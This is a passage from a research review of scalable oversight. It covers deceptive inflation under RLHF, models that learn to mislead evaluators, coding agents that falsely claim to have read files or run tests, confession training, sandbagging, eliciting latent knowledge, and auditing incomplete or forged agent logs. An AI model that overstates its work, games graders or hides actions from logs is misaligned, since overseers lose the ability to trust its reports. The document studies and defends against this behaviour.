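Standard RLHF failed in all four cases, and modelling the beliefs gave the best policy in three. It failed in the first row because of the ambiguity about the two kinds of success. More data would not have helped, since the learner already had the exact choice probabilities for all 28 pairs of runs. The second row has the same ambiguity, and Lang and colleagues attribute the success there to luck. Elsewhere they construct a case in which some return functions that fit the feedback lead to even worse policies than standard RLHF does.

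If the ambiguity is zero, the developer does not need to know B perfectly, because a small enough error in the assumed beliefs causes only a small error in the inferred return. But these examples have about seven states and a simulated evaluator whose beliefs the researchers chose, so they show that the method can work but don't show that anyone could apply it to a coding agent.

### If the evaluator knows the policy, or the agent can speak

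The evaluator in this model does not know which policy produced the run. If she did, and also knew how the environment worked and reasoned perfectly, the apparent return would equal the true return for every policy. For example, if she knew that the agent always tried to install CUDA and always hid its failures, she would conclude from a silent log that the installation had failed and value the run at −5. With a 50 percent chance of success, the policy's apparent return would be 0.5 × 11 − 0.5 × 5 = 3, the same as its true return.

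Lang and colleagues call this case unrealistic, and training makes it harder to approach because the evaluator's suspicion has to match the agent's current behavior. If a developer trains a reward model on comparisons of an early version of the agent and then optimizes a later version against it, the reward model still reflects the evaluator's suspicion of the early version while the agent's behavior changes.

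The model also assumes that the observation depends only on the state of the environment, so the agent cannot tell the evaluator how things went. Real agents, however, write reports. If the evaluator believed every report, an agent that always claimed success would have an apparent return of 11 in the CUDA example, well above the 4.5 for hiding errors. If she could ask the agent about the installation and rely on its answers, she would be close to seeing the whole run. Lang and colleagues suggest both questioning the agent and obtaining a few complete observations as alternatives to modelling beliefs, but when they wrote, nobody had a general method for getting truthful answers.

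### Modelling beliefs that nobody has written down

No evaluator has a probability for every possible sequence of states in a computer. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) replaces these probabilities with beliefs about a run's features, such as whether each payment route works, which is closer to how people think. Every run has a true strength for each feature, and its return is the sum of those strengths, each multiplied by the value the person places on that feature. After seeing an observation, the person forms a belief about the strengths and judges the run by applying the same values to the strengths she believes it has.

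An early experiment illustrates the idea. People trained a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball by evaluating videos of its attempts, and they sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball. If the developer knows that the evaluators believed the hand was holding the ball, she can treat their approval as approval of holding it, and stop rewarding the hand for only appearing to.

In the payment job, the features are "main route works" and "yen route works", worth 6 and 1 to the engineer. If the records lead her to believe either that both routes work or that neither does, she scores the runs 7 or 0, and the developer can infer the features' combined value but not their separate values. If another record lets her tell that only the main route works, she scores that run 6, and the developer can infer that the yen route is worth 1. The developer can then correct the score from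 7 to 6 for a run in which the agent repaired only the main route but the engineer believed both worked.

Lang and Forré call a belief model complete when feedback determines the return without ambiguity. This holds, for instance, if the true features of every possible run are a weighted sum of features that the evaluator believes in after some observation. The earlier model is a special case where the features are single steps from one state to the next. Their model also covers missing skill, as when an evaluator sees the whole run but can't judge one of its features, such as whether a proof is correct.

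However, the correction from 7 to 6 required the developer's system to have information the engineer lacked, namely that the yen route was still faulty. It also required a list of the engineer's features. Lang and Forré address the second requirement by replacing the exact belief model with one that "covers" it, meaning that it can represent every combination of values and feedback that the exact model allows. A complete covering model recovers the same return. Coverage holds when a linear translation exists from the covering model's features to the person's and agrees with that person's beliefs about what she observes.

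They propose to build such a model from a large pretrained model, whose internal representations may already contain the features that people use. The same representations might also supply the true features of a run, but only if they include the yen fault. The proposal is preliminary, and the paper does not test it. Li and colleagues are sceptical of the whole approach for agents because they think hand-specified belief states do not carry over to open-ended tasks in ordinary language.

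### Evaluators with three minutes to spare

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known experiment on misled evaluators, reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained small language models to answer questions about long stories and to write short programs, and asked people to judge the output before and after training. Evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer and ten to judge a program. They could read the story, or write and run their own tests, so they were limited mostly by time.

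| Task and training reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model for this task | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The answers were correct hardly more often than before. On the stories, the trained model had become better at defending wrong answers, using invented quotations and more consistent arguments. On the programming task, its wrong programs passed all the evaluators' tests, while the original model's wrong programs usually failed the first one. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, so reduced effort does not explain the difference. When Wen and colleagues trained on actual correctness instead, correctness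 improved and wrong answers misled people far less often, which suggests that the original reward caused the problem.

*Is the evidence in "Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF" valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) examined the code behind the earlier paper, which researchers had cited as evidence that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people. The reward models for the story task had never seen the stories. The model in training saw only the opening of each story, which in about 87 percent of cases contained too little information to answer the question. It could hardly learn to answer correctly, so it could improve only by becoming more persuasive.

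Chandna and colleagues reran the story task with the general reward model, a newer language model and step-by-step reasoning, and gave both the model and its judge the full text. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent, and the reward no longer rose at the expense of correctness. Wen and colleagues replied that they had limited the information deliberately, because real evaluators can't check long texts either, but they had not mentioned this in their paper.

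The rerun doesn't fully settle what caused the original effect. Chandna and colleagues attribute it entirely to the missing text, but when they removed the text again and kept their other changes, accuracy stayed near chance and did not fall as the reward rose. The newer model or its reasoning must therefore account for part of the difference. They also did not repeat the study with human evaluators or rerun the programming task, where the training code had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions.

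Neither experiment creates the situation that Lang and colleagues describe, in which the agent sees everything but the evaluator does not. The model and its judge both lacked the text in the original story task, and both had it in the corrected version. A proper test would give the full story to the model and withhold it from the reward model. The theory predicts the corrected result when the information gap disappears, so that result weakens the evidence for deceptive inflation without counting against the theorem. Chandna and colleagues do not dispute that the incentive exists, and note that it has already caused problems in products trained on their users' feedback.

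### Feedback after the consequences

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to the theory's conditions. In its main experiment, a chatbot advised a customer choosing among three products. The chatbot had a table of the products' features, and the customer could learn about them only by asking. A larger language model played the customer and rated the conversations, and the researchers trained the chatbot on these ratings.

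A separate score measures the customer's true utility. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying a product that lacks a required feature scores −1. Buying a suitable product scores the lowest available price for one divided by the price paid. If the cheapest suitable television cost $1,000 and the customer paid $1,250 for another, the score is 0.8.

When customers rated the advice straight after the conversation, satisfaction rose throughout training while true utility fell below zero. In one case, a customer wanted 8K resolution and none of the three televisions had it, but the trained chatbot said that two of them did. A customer who believes this rates the advice highly and then makes a purchase that scores −1, when the truth would have led to a score of 0.

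Liang and colleagues propose a remedy called hindsight simulation, which delays the rating. The simulated customer makes a decision, a language model simulates what follows (the television arrives without 8K), and the customer then rates the chatbot. With this change, true utility and satisfaction both rose during training, and in the television case the chatbot admitted that none of the products had 8K. The results were similar for restaurant recommendations and course advice. In a separate study, human participants also had higher utility and satisfaction with the chatbots trained on hindsight.

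The method works because the chatbot's words can change what a customer expects but not the outcome the simulator produces. Liang and colleagues point out that the simulator can be inaccurate, as long as its errors do not depend on what the chatbot said. The developer can ensure this by leaving the conversation out of the simulator's input. In Lang and colleagues' terms, the outcome becomes part of the observation, so two conversations that looked equally good no longer receive the same score.

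Hindsight helps only with consequences the evaluator sees. For the payment job, a developer could simulate a month of transactions and show the engineer the result before she rates the repair. She would see the yen fault if the simulation included yen payments. If its designer had overlooked yen, as the people who wrote the test suite had, she would see a month without errors and rate the partial repair even more highly than before.

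### A monitor that has to prove its case

Li and colleagues leave the evaluator's view unchanged and add a monitor that reads the full record of the run. The monitor either writes a criticism of the agent's conduct or reports that it found no deception, and a fixed verifier checks its answer against the record. The monitor's reward is c for exposing real deception, 0 for correctly reporting none, and −c for anything else, including a false accusation. The agent receives its usual reward minus a penalty for each deception the verifier confirms. Both the agent and the monitor keep learning, so the monitor can learn to recognize new tricks the agent finds.

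In the CUDA example, with a 50 percent chance of success and 50 percent suspicion, hiding errors looks 1 unit better than logging them. Half of the runs contain a failure that could be exposed, so a penalty above 2 for each exposed failure would make hiding errors worse than logging them. Li and colleagues' theorem requires a penalty above 3 because it compares the average penalty with the full overestimate of 1.5. They prove that with a perfect verifier and a large enough penalty, the monitor exposes all deception and the agent avoids it in every equilibrium of their game. The result still holds with some verifier error, as long as the average score for any criticism is off by less than c/2 and the penalty remains large enough.

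In tests on models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, the method reduced deception on a role-playing task by 26 percent more than the best alternative. Compared with the best alternatives, it raised the rate of success without deception by 15.3 percent on a search task and 39.8 percent on a simulated shopping task. The gains persisted when a weaker model monitored a stronger one.

This method requires a record that contains the evidence and a verifier that can recognize it, but unlike the belief models, it does not require anyone to specify what the evaluator thinks. In the payment job, the monitor could quote the yen warning from the files the agent had opened and point out that no yen test followed. SWE-agent never saved the replies it rejected, so the monitor could not have quoted those.

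## How accurately agents report their own work

A monitor has to search the record for whatever the agent left out. It would be easier for the engineer to ask the agent, which already knows which files it read, what it tested and what it still doubts. Most coding agents report this kind of information at the end of a job anyway. In 2026, several research groups compared such reports with what the agents had done, and found that the reports often overstated the work.

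### Claims to have read every file

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) tested twelve models on five reviewing jobs that were long but feasible. One job was to check 240 mathematical proofs before sign-off, and another was to plan a software team's next stretch of work from 519 documents. The other three were code reviews, such as a security audit of a billing service. The prompts asked the agent to say how it had scoped its review and did not pressure it to exaggerate.

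A program checks the claims by finding, for each file, the lines that appear in no other file. The file counts as touched if at least one of those lines appears in the output of the agent's tools. Opening the file, searching it or printing it along with others can all count, but seeing only its name does not. A file also counts if a subagent (a helper that the main agent starts) reads it.

If the agent missed any files, a language model compares the agent's final report with the list of missed files and classifies the report as falsely claiming full coverage, not mentioning the missed files or disclosing them. Smyth and colleagues repeated this classification eight times for each run, and all eight results matched in 91 percent of cases.

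The agents missed at least one file in 774 of 1,140 runs. The last three columns of the table divide up those incomplete runs.

| Model | Runs that missed a file | Falsely claimed full coverage | Did not mention the gap | Admitted the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75% | 64% | 19% | 17% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 61% | 59% | 0% | 41% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53% | 74% | 2% | 25% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 78% | 56% | 40% | 4% |
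| GPT-5.6-terra | 82% | 34% | 56% | 10% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59% | 58% | 37% | 5% |
| Grok-4.6 | 82% | 10% | 66% | 24% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (two jobs only) | 100% | 55% | 30% | 15% |
| GLM-5.3 | 60% | 52% | 13% | 35% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 60% | 58% | 8% | 33% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 67% | 63% | 22% | 15% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 57% | 74% | 9% | 18% |
| All models | 68% | 53% | 28% | 20% |

In the most extreme example, Claude Sonnet 5 opened only one of the 240 proofs but reported that it had read them all in full. Other reports were misleading without containing a false statement. GPT-5.6-terra truthfully wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" of a payments service, but compiling a file does not show the model its contents, and it had never opened 85 of the modules.

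The test is lenient because it counts a file as read if the agent saw even one line of it. In 18 percent of the runs where the agent saw some of every file, it saw less than half of the lines. One agent reported that it had read all 240 proofs and checked their steps after seeing 57 percent of the text, and the test counts that review as complete. However, Smyth and colleagues made the collections large and scattered the evidence because simpler collections did not reliably produce false claims. The rates therefore apply to demanding reviews, and an agent fixing a single bug may report its work more accurately.

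Each collection also contained one to four planted defects. Agents that falsely claimed full coverage missed 58 percent of these, compared with 32 percent for agents that touched every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more, 77 percent, partly because many were checking proofs, where the defects were hard to spot, but their users knew that the review was incomplete.

More thorough work reduces the number of misleading reports without making agents more candid. In a further 1,200 runs, Smyth and colleagues either required or prohibited subagents. Requiring them cut the number of incomplete reviews from 342 to 195 out of 600. The share of incomplete reviews with a misleading report (a false claim or silence about the gap) rose from 81 to 94 percent. But the number of misleading reports fell from 276 to 183, because fewer agents had a gap to disclose.

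### Reports in everyday development

Tests like these don't show how often reports go wrong in ordinary use. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) studied real conversations between developers and coding agents, from public projects whose developers had agreed to share their logs. It compared 435 randomly sampled reports with the record of the preceding work and found that 162 of them (37 percent) contained at least one claim that the record contradicted or did not support.

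To learn what kinds of claims agents get wrong, they also studied 339 claims from conversations in which a user objected and the agent conceded the point. Some claims are of more than one kind.

| Category | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | The agent reported "Done" after sending a change to the wrong repository |
| Misreported observations | 13.3% | The agent counted 14 pending tasks when there were 10 |
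| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% | The agent blamed one audio component for silence without isolating the cause |
| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | The agent called a new release healthy on the basis of a check on the old one |

These shares describe the mistakes that users notice. A developer has more reason to object when a supposedly finished feature fails than when an agent understates its success. So the 69.3 percent does not measure how much more often agents overstate their success than understate it.

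Many of the false claims accompanied real work. Before the agent sent its change to the wrong repository, it had merged the code and passed 225 tests. In the payment job, too, the main route works and the tests pass.

Explicitly asking an agent to verify its work does not guarantee an accurate answer. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), an analysis of 20,574 coding sessions, describes a developer who asked an agent to recheck a task item by item and confirm that the feature worked. The agent replied that all ten items were in place. The developer then tried the feature and got an error because the database lacked a required column.

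A second model can catch many of these claims if it has the record. FaithDetector, which Yang and colleagues built from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, splits a report into separate claims and compares each with the record, using the categories above as a guide. On 2,356 claims, it found 87 percent of the unfaithful ones. GPT-6 Astra found 60 percent when it was given the same record and simply asked to find any unfaithful claims. Of the claims FaithDetector flagged, 91 percent were unfaithful, compared with 79 percent for the simple request.

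The researchers who designed the detector also decided which claims were unfaithful, so it may perform less well by someone else's standards. It also sometimes requires too much evidence. For example, it flagged a claim that installing some packages had created a particular file, because the agent had not looked for the file afterwards. The detector also depends on the agent's log, which may be incomplete.

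An overseer without a detector can still learn something from whether an agent claims to have finished or admits that it didn't. In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to build or improve other agents, and compared 61 of the coding agents' final reports with the records of the work. The records contradicted nine of the 40 reports in which agents claimed completion, and none of the 21 in which they admitted partial completion or failure. In one of the nine, GPT-5.6 Sol said that its final program produced the required output on both test cases, but it had never run that version.

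If the nine contradicted reports had been distributed at random among the 61, the chance that all nine would be completion claims is less than 2 percent. But there are too few admissions to show that admissions are always accurate. Even if 13 percent of admissions were wrong, a sample of 21 would contain no wrong ones about one time in twenty. The pattern is consistent with the theory of disclosure, in which a report against the sender's interest is easier to believe.

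### What developers measure

Developers now run their own tests for false reports and publish the results in system cards, the documents that accompany a new model. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic's cards for its Claude 5 models include scores for false completion claims and, in one card, a warning that Opus 5 may pass on subagents' claims without checking them. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists overclaiming success among the misaligned behaviours the company found in coding work.

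Some published results look far better than those for file reviews. Digital Applied (2026) reports figures from Anthropic's card for Fable 5, in which models had to summarize a coding session with failing tests and unfinished features. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a dishonest summary 65.2 percent of the time, compared with 4.6 percent for Fable 5 and 3.7 percent for Opus 4.8. Yet Fable 5 falsely claimed full coverage in 39 of its 100 file reviews. This may be because a failed test produces an error message that the model can repeat in its summary, while nothing appears in the log when an agent does not open a file. If so, a good score on summarizing coding sessions is weak evidence that an agent would report accurately on the payment job, where the agent failed by not running a test.

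Newer models have not improved in every respect. *Section 4a*, a summary of Anthropic's April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, lists large reductions in misleading claims about the model's own actions. But Anthropic found the later Mythos 5.1 less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. It was more willing to assert something false when the operator's standing instructions (the system prompt) called for it. In its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI measures how often the model reasons about how it will be graded, and cautions that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

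### Why training could favour false reports

Suppose a developer trains a model on file reviews with GRPO, and the grader sees only the final report. In four of eight attempts, the agent reads every file and says so. In two, it reads half of them and claims to have read them all. In the last two, it reads half and admits it. The grader cannot distinguish the true claims from the false ones, so it gives all six of those reports a reward of 1. It gives the other two 0.6 because they are reports of incomplete reviews.

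The average reward is 0.9, so false claims get the same positive advantage as true ones, and only admissions get a negative advantage. Training on these attempts makes admissions rarer and gives the model no reason to read more files. This is what Lang and colleagues call deceptive inflation, with the agent's own words as part of what the overseer observes.

Smyth and colleagues offer this as one possible explanation for what they found. They also suggest that the training tasks may have been so easy that the model always did the work it reported. Finishing the work and reporting it finished would then have earned the same reward every time, even from a grader that could not be fooled. The model could have learned to do either, and the difference would show only on longer jobs.

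Plain error is a third possibility. In the proof review, some models restated a faulty step in its correct form and then certified that they had checked every line. They may have recognized a familiar argument and filled in its usual steps. Error is also likely in *CodeActionBench* (2026), where agents control a robot and judge from camera images and sensor readings whether they have succeeded, because an agent can misread an image. GPT-6 Astra claimed success in 3 of 20 failed attempts. Claude Opus 5 did so in 13 of 38 with one harness and 11 of 41 with another.

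Two findings are hard to explain by random error alone. The mistakes in AgentSWE lean toward reporting success, whereas a confused agent should sometimes report a failure that did not happen. More capable models should also make fewer errors, but Smyth and colleagues found that, within the Claude and GPT families, they were about as likely to mislead as less capable ones once they had left files unread. Neither finding proves that graders caused the misreporting, because models could also have learned optimistic reporting from human text.

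Evidence from training is more direct. OpenAI's o3 model made false claims about its own actions, which OpenAI attributed to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. Yang and colleagues cite Qwen-AgentWorld, a model that simulates the environments agents work in. When its developers trained it to score well with a judge, it learned to add assurances of success to its output, which raised its scores without making the simulation more accurate.

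These cases show that a reward can produce unfounded assurances, but not that it produced the false claims in the file reviews. A developer could test whether it did by training two copies of a model on the same long jobs, one with a grader that checks the report against the record of the work and one with a grader that is given only the report. If the grader is the cause, only the second copy should learn to claim more work than it did.

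OpenAI responded to the o3 problem by training on impossible tasks and rewarding the model for admitting that it had failed. The GPT-5.6 models came out after that change, but their reports were still misleading in 93.6 percent of the file reviews they had not completed. Training a model to admit that a task is impossible may not teach it to admit that it skipped part of a feasible task.

### A separate report rewarded only for honesty

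OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to stop penalizing admissions. The model answers the user as usual. A system message then asks it for a second report, called a confession, with three parts:

- every instruction and goal that the answer should have met, including unstated ones;
- an analysis of whether the answer met each of them;
- any uncertainties or difficult judgement calls.

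A separate reward model scores the confession for completeness and accuracy. This score trains only the confession, and the model's admissions don't change the reward for its main answer. In the file review, an agent that falsely claimed full coverage would keep its reward of 1 and could earn more by confessing. According to ML Safety Newsletter's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, the researchers used this procedure for a quarter of the training and ordinary task training for the rest.

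A model that can fool the grader of its main answer might also fool the grader of its confession. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* that telling the truth in the confession will usually be easier. Suppose a coding problem is so hard that an honest attempt passes the tests 10 percent of the time, while a trick passes 50 percent of the time, so reward favours the trick. The model can then deny the trick in its confession or explain it. Even if the confession grader would believe a denial half the time, explaining the trick earns more reward as long as the grader accepts a true confession more than half the time. The grader should be able to do that easily, because the model can point to the trick and the grader has only that to verify.

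OpenAI deliberately used a weak judge to grade both a model's answers and its confessions, in which it reported its own failures. The tasks set exact word counts for each sentence, and the judge was bad at counting. The model learned to fool the judge by writing "(12)" after sentences that did not have twelve words. But its confessions became more accurate over the same training, until it admitted nearly every failure. The judge could not find the miscounted sentences in the answer, but could confirm them once the model confessed to them.

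Across a range of tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, a version of GPT-5 Thinking broke its instructions and then failed to confess in 4.4 percent of its answers. OpenAI calculates this figure as a share of all answers, including those in which the model behaved well. If the model had misbehaved in a quarter of its answers, for example, it would have left about 18 percent of its misbehaviour unconfessed.

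OpenAI found that in almost all the missed cases, the model was confused about its instructions or had not realized that it had made a mistake. In the payment job, a confession could therefore reveal the problem if the agent had set the yen warning aside to save time, but not if it had never connected the warning with its own repair.

Barak and colleagues later compared confessions before and after a somewhat improved version of the training. The training made little difference when the model had behaved well. When it had misbehaved, the trained model was much more likely to admit that it had failed an objective, whereas the untrained model often said it was unsure. The exception was a test of sandbagging (deliberately doing badly) in which the model believed that a high score would prevent its release. In that test, the trained model often admitted to giving wrong answers but did not explain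 why.

The researchers also gave a monitoring model the confessions, either with the confessing model's written reasoning or in place of it. Confessions helped in some tests, but in many the monitor did better with the reasoning. The fixed format may be partly responsible, because the confessing model answers the questions in a form, and those questions can't cover problems that the form's writers didn't think of.

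Confessions expose bad behaviour but don't prevent it. If a developer tried to prevent the behaviour by penalizing what the model confessed to, confessing would again lower the model's reward. The experiments were also small, and OpenAI calls them a proof of concept.

Training models to admit factual mistakes when asked can also make them more honest about hidden objectives. Li et al. (2026), in *Spilling the Beans*, trained models this way, then gave them hidden objectives to pursue and questioned them. Hidden objectives were detected in the trained models with an F1 score of 0.98. This score reflects both missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. The original models lied under the same questioning, and their score was 0. The trained models also revealed between 28 and 100 percent of the details of their objectives.

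### When nobody can check the answer

The argument for confessions requires that a judge be more likely to accept a true admission than a false denial. This may not hold for subtle faults. If the judge would believe a denial 99 percent of the time, but would understand and accept the true explanation only 95 percent of the time, the model gets more reward by denying the fault.

Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu analysed an extreme version of this problem in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a 2021 report from the Alignment Research Center. In their example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault, and people watch through a camera. A thief could take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the lens. The camera image would still look perfect, but the AI may have internal information that the diamond is gone. Christiano, Cotra and Xu ask how to train a reporter, a part of the system that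 answers questions using the AI's internal information.

The obvious method is to train the reporter on questions that people can answer for themselves. But at least two kinds of reporter would learn to give the right answers. A direct translator answers from the AI's own information. A human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the evidence that person can see. In the payment job, they would answer the question "Does the program work?" like this:

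| | Program works, tests pass | Program fails, a test fails | Yen route fails, tests pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer people use for training | Yes | No | None, if they leave out cases they cannot judge |
| Direct translator | Yes | No | No |
| Human simulator | Yes | No | Yes |

A direct translator and a human simulator fit the training data equally well, because they differ only in the third column. Training on real data can favour the simulator, because people sometimes give wrong answers without realizing it. Suppose 2 percent of the training examples belong in the third column, and people have answered "yes" to them. A perfect direct translator then agrees with 98 percent of the training answers, and a perfect human simulator agrees with all of them.

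A real simulator would make some mistakes, though, because it has to predict what the person saw and how she interpreted it, which the translator doesn't have to do. If the simulator were wrong in 5 percent of cases, it would match only 95 percent of the answers, and the translator would score higher. The translator's advantage shrinks as models get better at predicting people.

The 2021 report looks for a method that would work even in the worst case, so it tests each proposal by trying to describe a situation in which training still produces a human simulator. For example, a developer might favour the simpler reporter, but this fails if the AI's concepts are so unlike ours that translating them is more complicated than predicting a person's answer. She might also hire better-informed people to supply the answers, but the AI may still have information that they lack.

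Confession training resembles the proposal, but it does not solve this problem. The model that writes the confession also did the work, so it can draw on the same internal information, like the reporter in the vault. In the word-count experiment, the model admitted failures that its judge had missed, which is encouraging. But the judge could verify those admissions afterwards, and the hardest cases are those where it can't. Most of the false claims in this section can also be verified once someone points them out. For example, an engineer who hears about the yen comment can open the file and read it, so the payment job requires only an agent that mentions the comment.

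Researchers can plant faults to train a model to report some problems that a judge would not notice. Because they know what they planted, they can reward the model for reporting a fault that leaves no visible sign. This helps only if the model also reports faults that nobody planted, and it might instead learn to recognize planted faults and report only those.

Another approach is to examine the model's internal activity instead of asking it questions. *Section 4a* describes how Anthropic found internal signs of concealment while Mythos Preview was breaking rules, even when its written reasoning showed none. So a model's internal activity can contain evidence of misconduct that its own account leaves out. But to interpret these signs, researchers need examples in which they already know what the model was doing. They have no such examples for facts that no person can establish, which is the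 problem the 2021 report began with.

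## Auditing a run from an incomplete record

An auditor who doubts an agent's report can compare it with the rest of the record, but the record may also have gaps. In October 2026, Zhao proved that these gaps make some claims impossible to settle, however carefully the auditor reads. Experiments published a month earlier suggest that readers rarely notice when something is missing. A second account of the run helps far more than a better reader, as long as the agent's harness does not control that account.

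### Two histories with the same record

Suppose the engineer wants to know whether the agent tried a yen payment before it reported the repair. The agent may have tried one without the harness saving the step, or it may never have tried. If the log is the same either way, she can't find out which happened by rereading it.

Let R(h) be the records that a history h leaves for the auditor. Her method is a rule that takes these records and returns one of three verdicts on a claim: "supported", "contradicted" or "undecidable". Zhao calls the rule sound if it returns "supported" only when the claim is true and "contradicted" only when it is false. Suppose R(h₁) = R(h₂), but the claim is true in h₁ and false in h₂. The rule has the same input in both histories, so it must return the same verdict. "Supported" would be wrong in h₂ and "contradicted" would be wrong in h₁, so a sound rule must return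 "undecidable" for both.

An auditor can still learn something from an incomplete log. Suppose an agent sends one unapproved email in 10 percent of months, and its log omits such an email one time in five. A log with no unapproved email then lowers the probability of a violation that month from 10 percent to 0.02/(0.02 + 0.90), or about 2 percent. That may be low enough for many purposes, but the calculation requires the omission rate, which the auditor can't get from the log.

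Some claims are too vague to check against any record. Zhao calls a claim auditable when four things are specified before the verdict: the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records needed and who writes them, and the rule for deciding. "Our agent is safe" specifies none of these. The auditor must also be able to obtain the records. A claim that specifies all four can still be undecidable if one of the records is lost.

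### Refuting a claim and supporting it

Many claims about agents are universal, such as the claim that a person approves every external email. An auditor can refute this one by finding a single external email that the agent sent without approval, whatever else is missing from the record.

Supporting the claim that every email had approval is harder. If the agent sent one unapproved email that left no trace in the auditor's records, she would read the same records as if that email had never been sent, so the claim is undecidable. She can support it only if her records would have shown any unapproved email. In Zhao's model, records that the agent and its operators write can't meet this condition, because the agent and operators can leave things out.

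Zhao's email case shows how much this demands. The firm's public statement does not say which emails, approvals or dates it covers, so Zhao replaces it with the narrower claim that all of the agent's external emails with attachments in March 2026 complied with version 3 of a particular policy. The policy requires each such email to have a grant, a permission from the firm's authorization server. A signed-in person must approve the grant before the email goes out, and the grant must specify the recipient and the attachment's hash (a short code computed from the file, which changes if the file does). The auditor has the agent's log, the server's log of grants, and the log of a mail gateway that every external email must pass through.

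| Evidence | Finding | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Only the agent's configuration | The March claim is undecidable | It shows what the agent could send, not what it sent |
| Three logs agree on recipient and attachment, and the server logged a person's approval before delivery | This email complied | Each log has a different writer |
| A confirmation in the chat window and a delivery, but no grant in a complete server log | This email broke the policy, so the March claim is false | A confirmation is not a grant |
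| A delivery with no grant named, and the server's log for that hour lost | Undecidable for this email | The missing log might have held the grant |
| A delivery from the agent's account that the agent's signed log does not contain, and no grant | Undecidable for this email | Someone else may have used the account |

A grant's absence from the server's log refutes the claim only if the log is complete. If the log for that hour is lost, the grant may still have existed. Refuting a claim can therefore also require a complete record when the violation is something that did not happen. Similarly, an engineer can conclude that the agent never ran the yen test only if her record would have contained it.

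Even if the email with only a chat confirmation had never gone out, the auditor would have had to match every delivery in the gateway's log to a grant before she could support the March claim. If the gateway had delivered 40 emails with attachments, she would have needed to match all 40. She would also have needed evidence that no email could bypass the gateway.

Even a "supported" verdict would cover less than the firm's public statement. The rewritten claim leaves out emails without attachments, and it allows a person to approve a batch of documents for one recipient at once. Zhao defends batch approval because people asked to approve every action separately may stop paying attention. But an operator who helps word the claim could choose wording that is easy to support, so anyone relying on the verdict should compare the rewritten claim with the firm's original statement. The verdict also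 can't establish what the person who approved an email understood.

Zhao has not tested the method on real audits. The model also assumes that the agent and its operators may omit actions but never record one that did not happen. This is plausible for the email with only a chat confirmation, because the evidence of the violation comes from the agent's own log, and an agent has little reason to invent evidence against itself. It is less plausible for an entry in the agent's favour, such as a passed test.

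### What a sealed log leaves out

Some developers protect a log with a hash chain, in which each entry includes a hash of the one before. If somebody later changes entry 2, its hash no longer matches the copy in entry 3. A digital signature also shows who vouched for the entries. In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) rank logs by integrity, from unprotected, through append-only and hash-chained, to signed. They found that checking actions before they run and keeping tamper-evident records of them added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds.

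A hash chain takes little compute, but it protects only the entries that somebody wrote. If the harness leaves out an email, it computes the chain over the remaining entries and every hash matches. In Zhao's case, the agent's log passed verification with three emails in it, although the gateway had delivered four. An operator who can rewrite the whole log and recompute every hash can also change existing entries undetected, unless an outside party holds a copy of an earlier hash.

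Dai and colleagues tested a hash chain on aider, a coding harness, by making aider write false records while it ran. In 14 runs it omitted one of the model's replies, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. All 28 records passed the hash chain's verification.

Financial auditors check separately for occurrence (whether recorded events happened) and completeness (whether the books contain every event). To test completeness, they start from an outside source, such as a confirmation from a customer, and look for the matching entry. This is difficult with AI agents because there is usually no outside source. Dai and colleagues examined the code of sixteen agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. Three kept an append-only log written by their own software, and the other thirteen didn't keep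 even that.

A language model did this review, quoting the file and line behind each verdict. A model from another company agreed on fifteen of the sixteen and also found no framework that met the standard. No person checked these particular verdicts, and the review excluded products without public code, such as Claude Code. Shi and DiFranzo found a similar pattern in 63 papers and other public documents about agents. Of these, 37 clearly showed monitoring logs, but only 4 clearly described a validator independent of the agent. Developers may have controls they do not publish.

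A record can also mislead unintentionally, as with the replies that SWE-agent rejected and did not save. If one of those replies had tried to delete a file, the record would not show the attempt. Dai and colleagues compared 365 unaltered records from five harnesses with an outside log and found 33 that would mislead a reader, nearly all from SWE-agent.

### What readers notice

An incomplete record can still be very useful. In their main experiment, Dai and colleagues ran each of the five harnesses twice on fourteen coding tasks, for 140 runs. Three language models then examined each run using the harness's record, the output of the failing test from before the run, and the final code change. Claude Sonnet 5 correctly named the fault the agent had been working on in 91 percent of runs, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 81 percent, and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 74 percent. With only the final code, none exceeded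 17 percent.

The examiners were much worse at judging the quality of their own evidence. They had to quote the passages they relied on, and a fixed rule then traced each passage to its source. Any passage the agent had not written itself counted as corroborated. This standard is generous because it includes tool output that only the harness had saved.

| Examiner | Evidence it called corroborated | Evidence the rule found corroborated |
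|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 87% | 69% |
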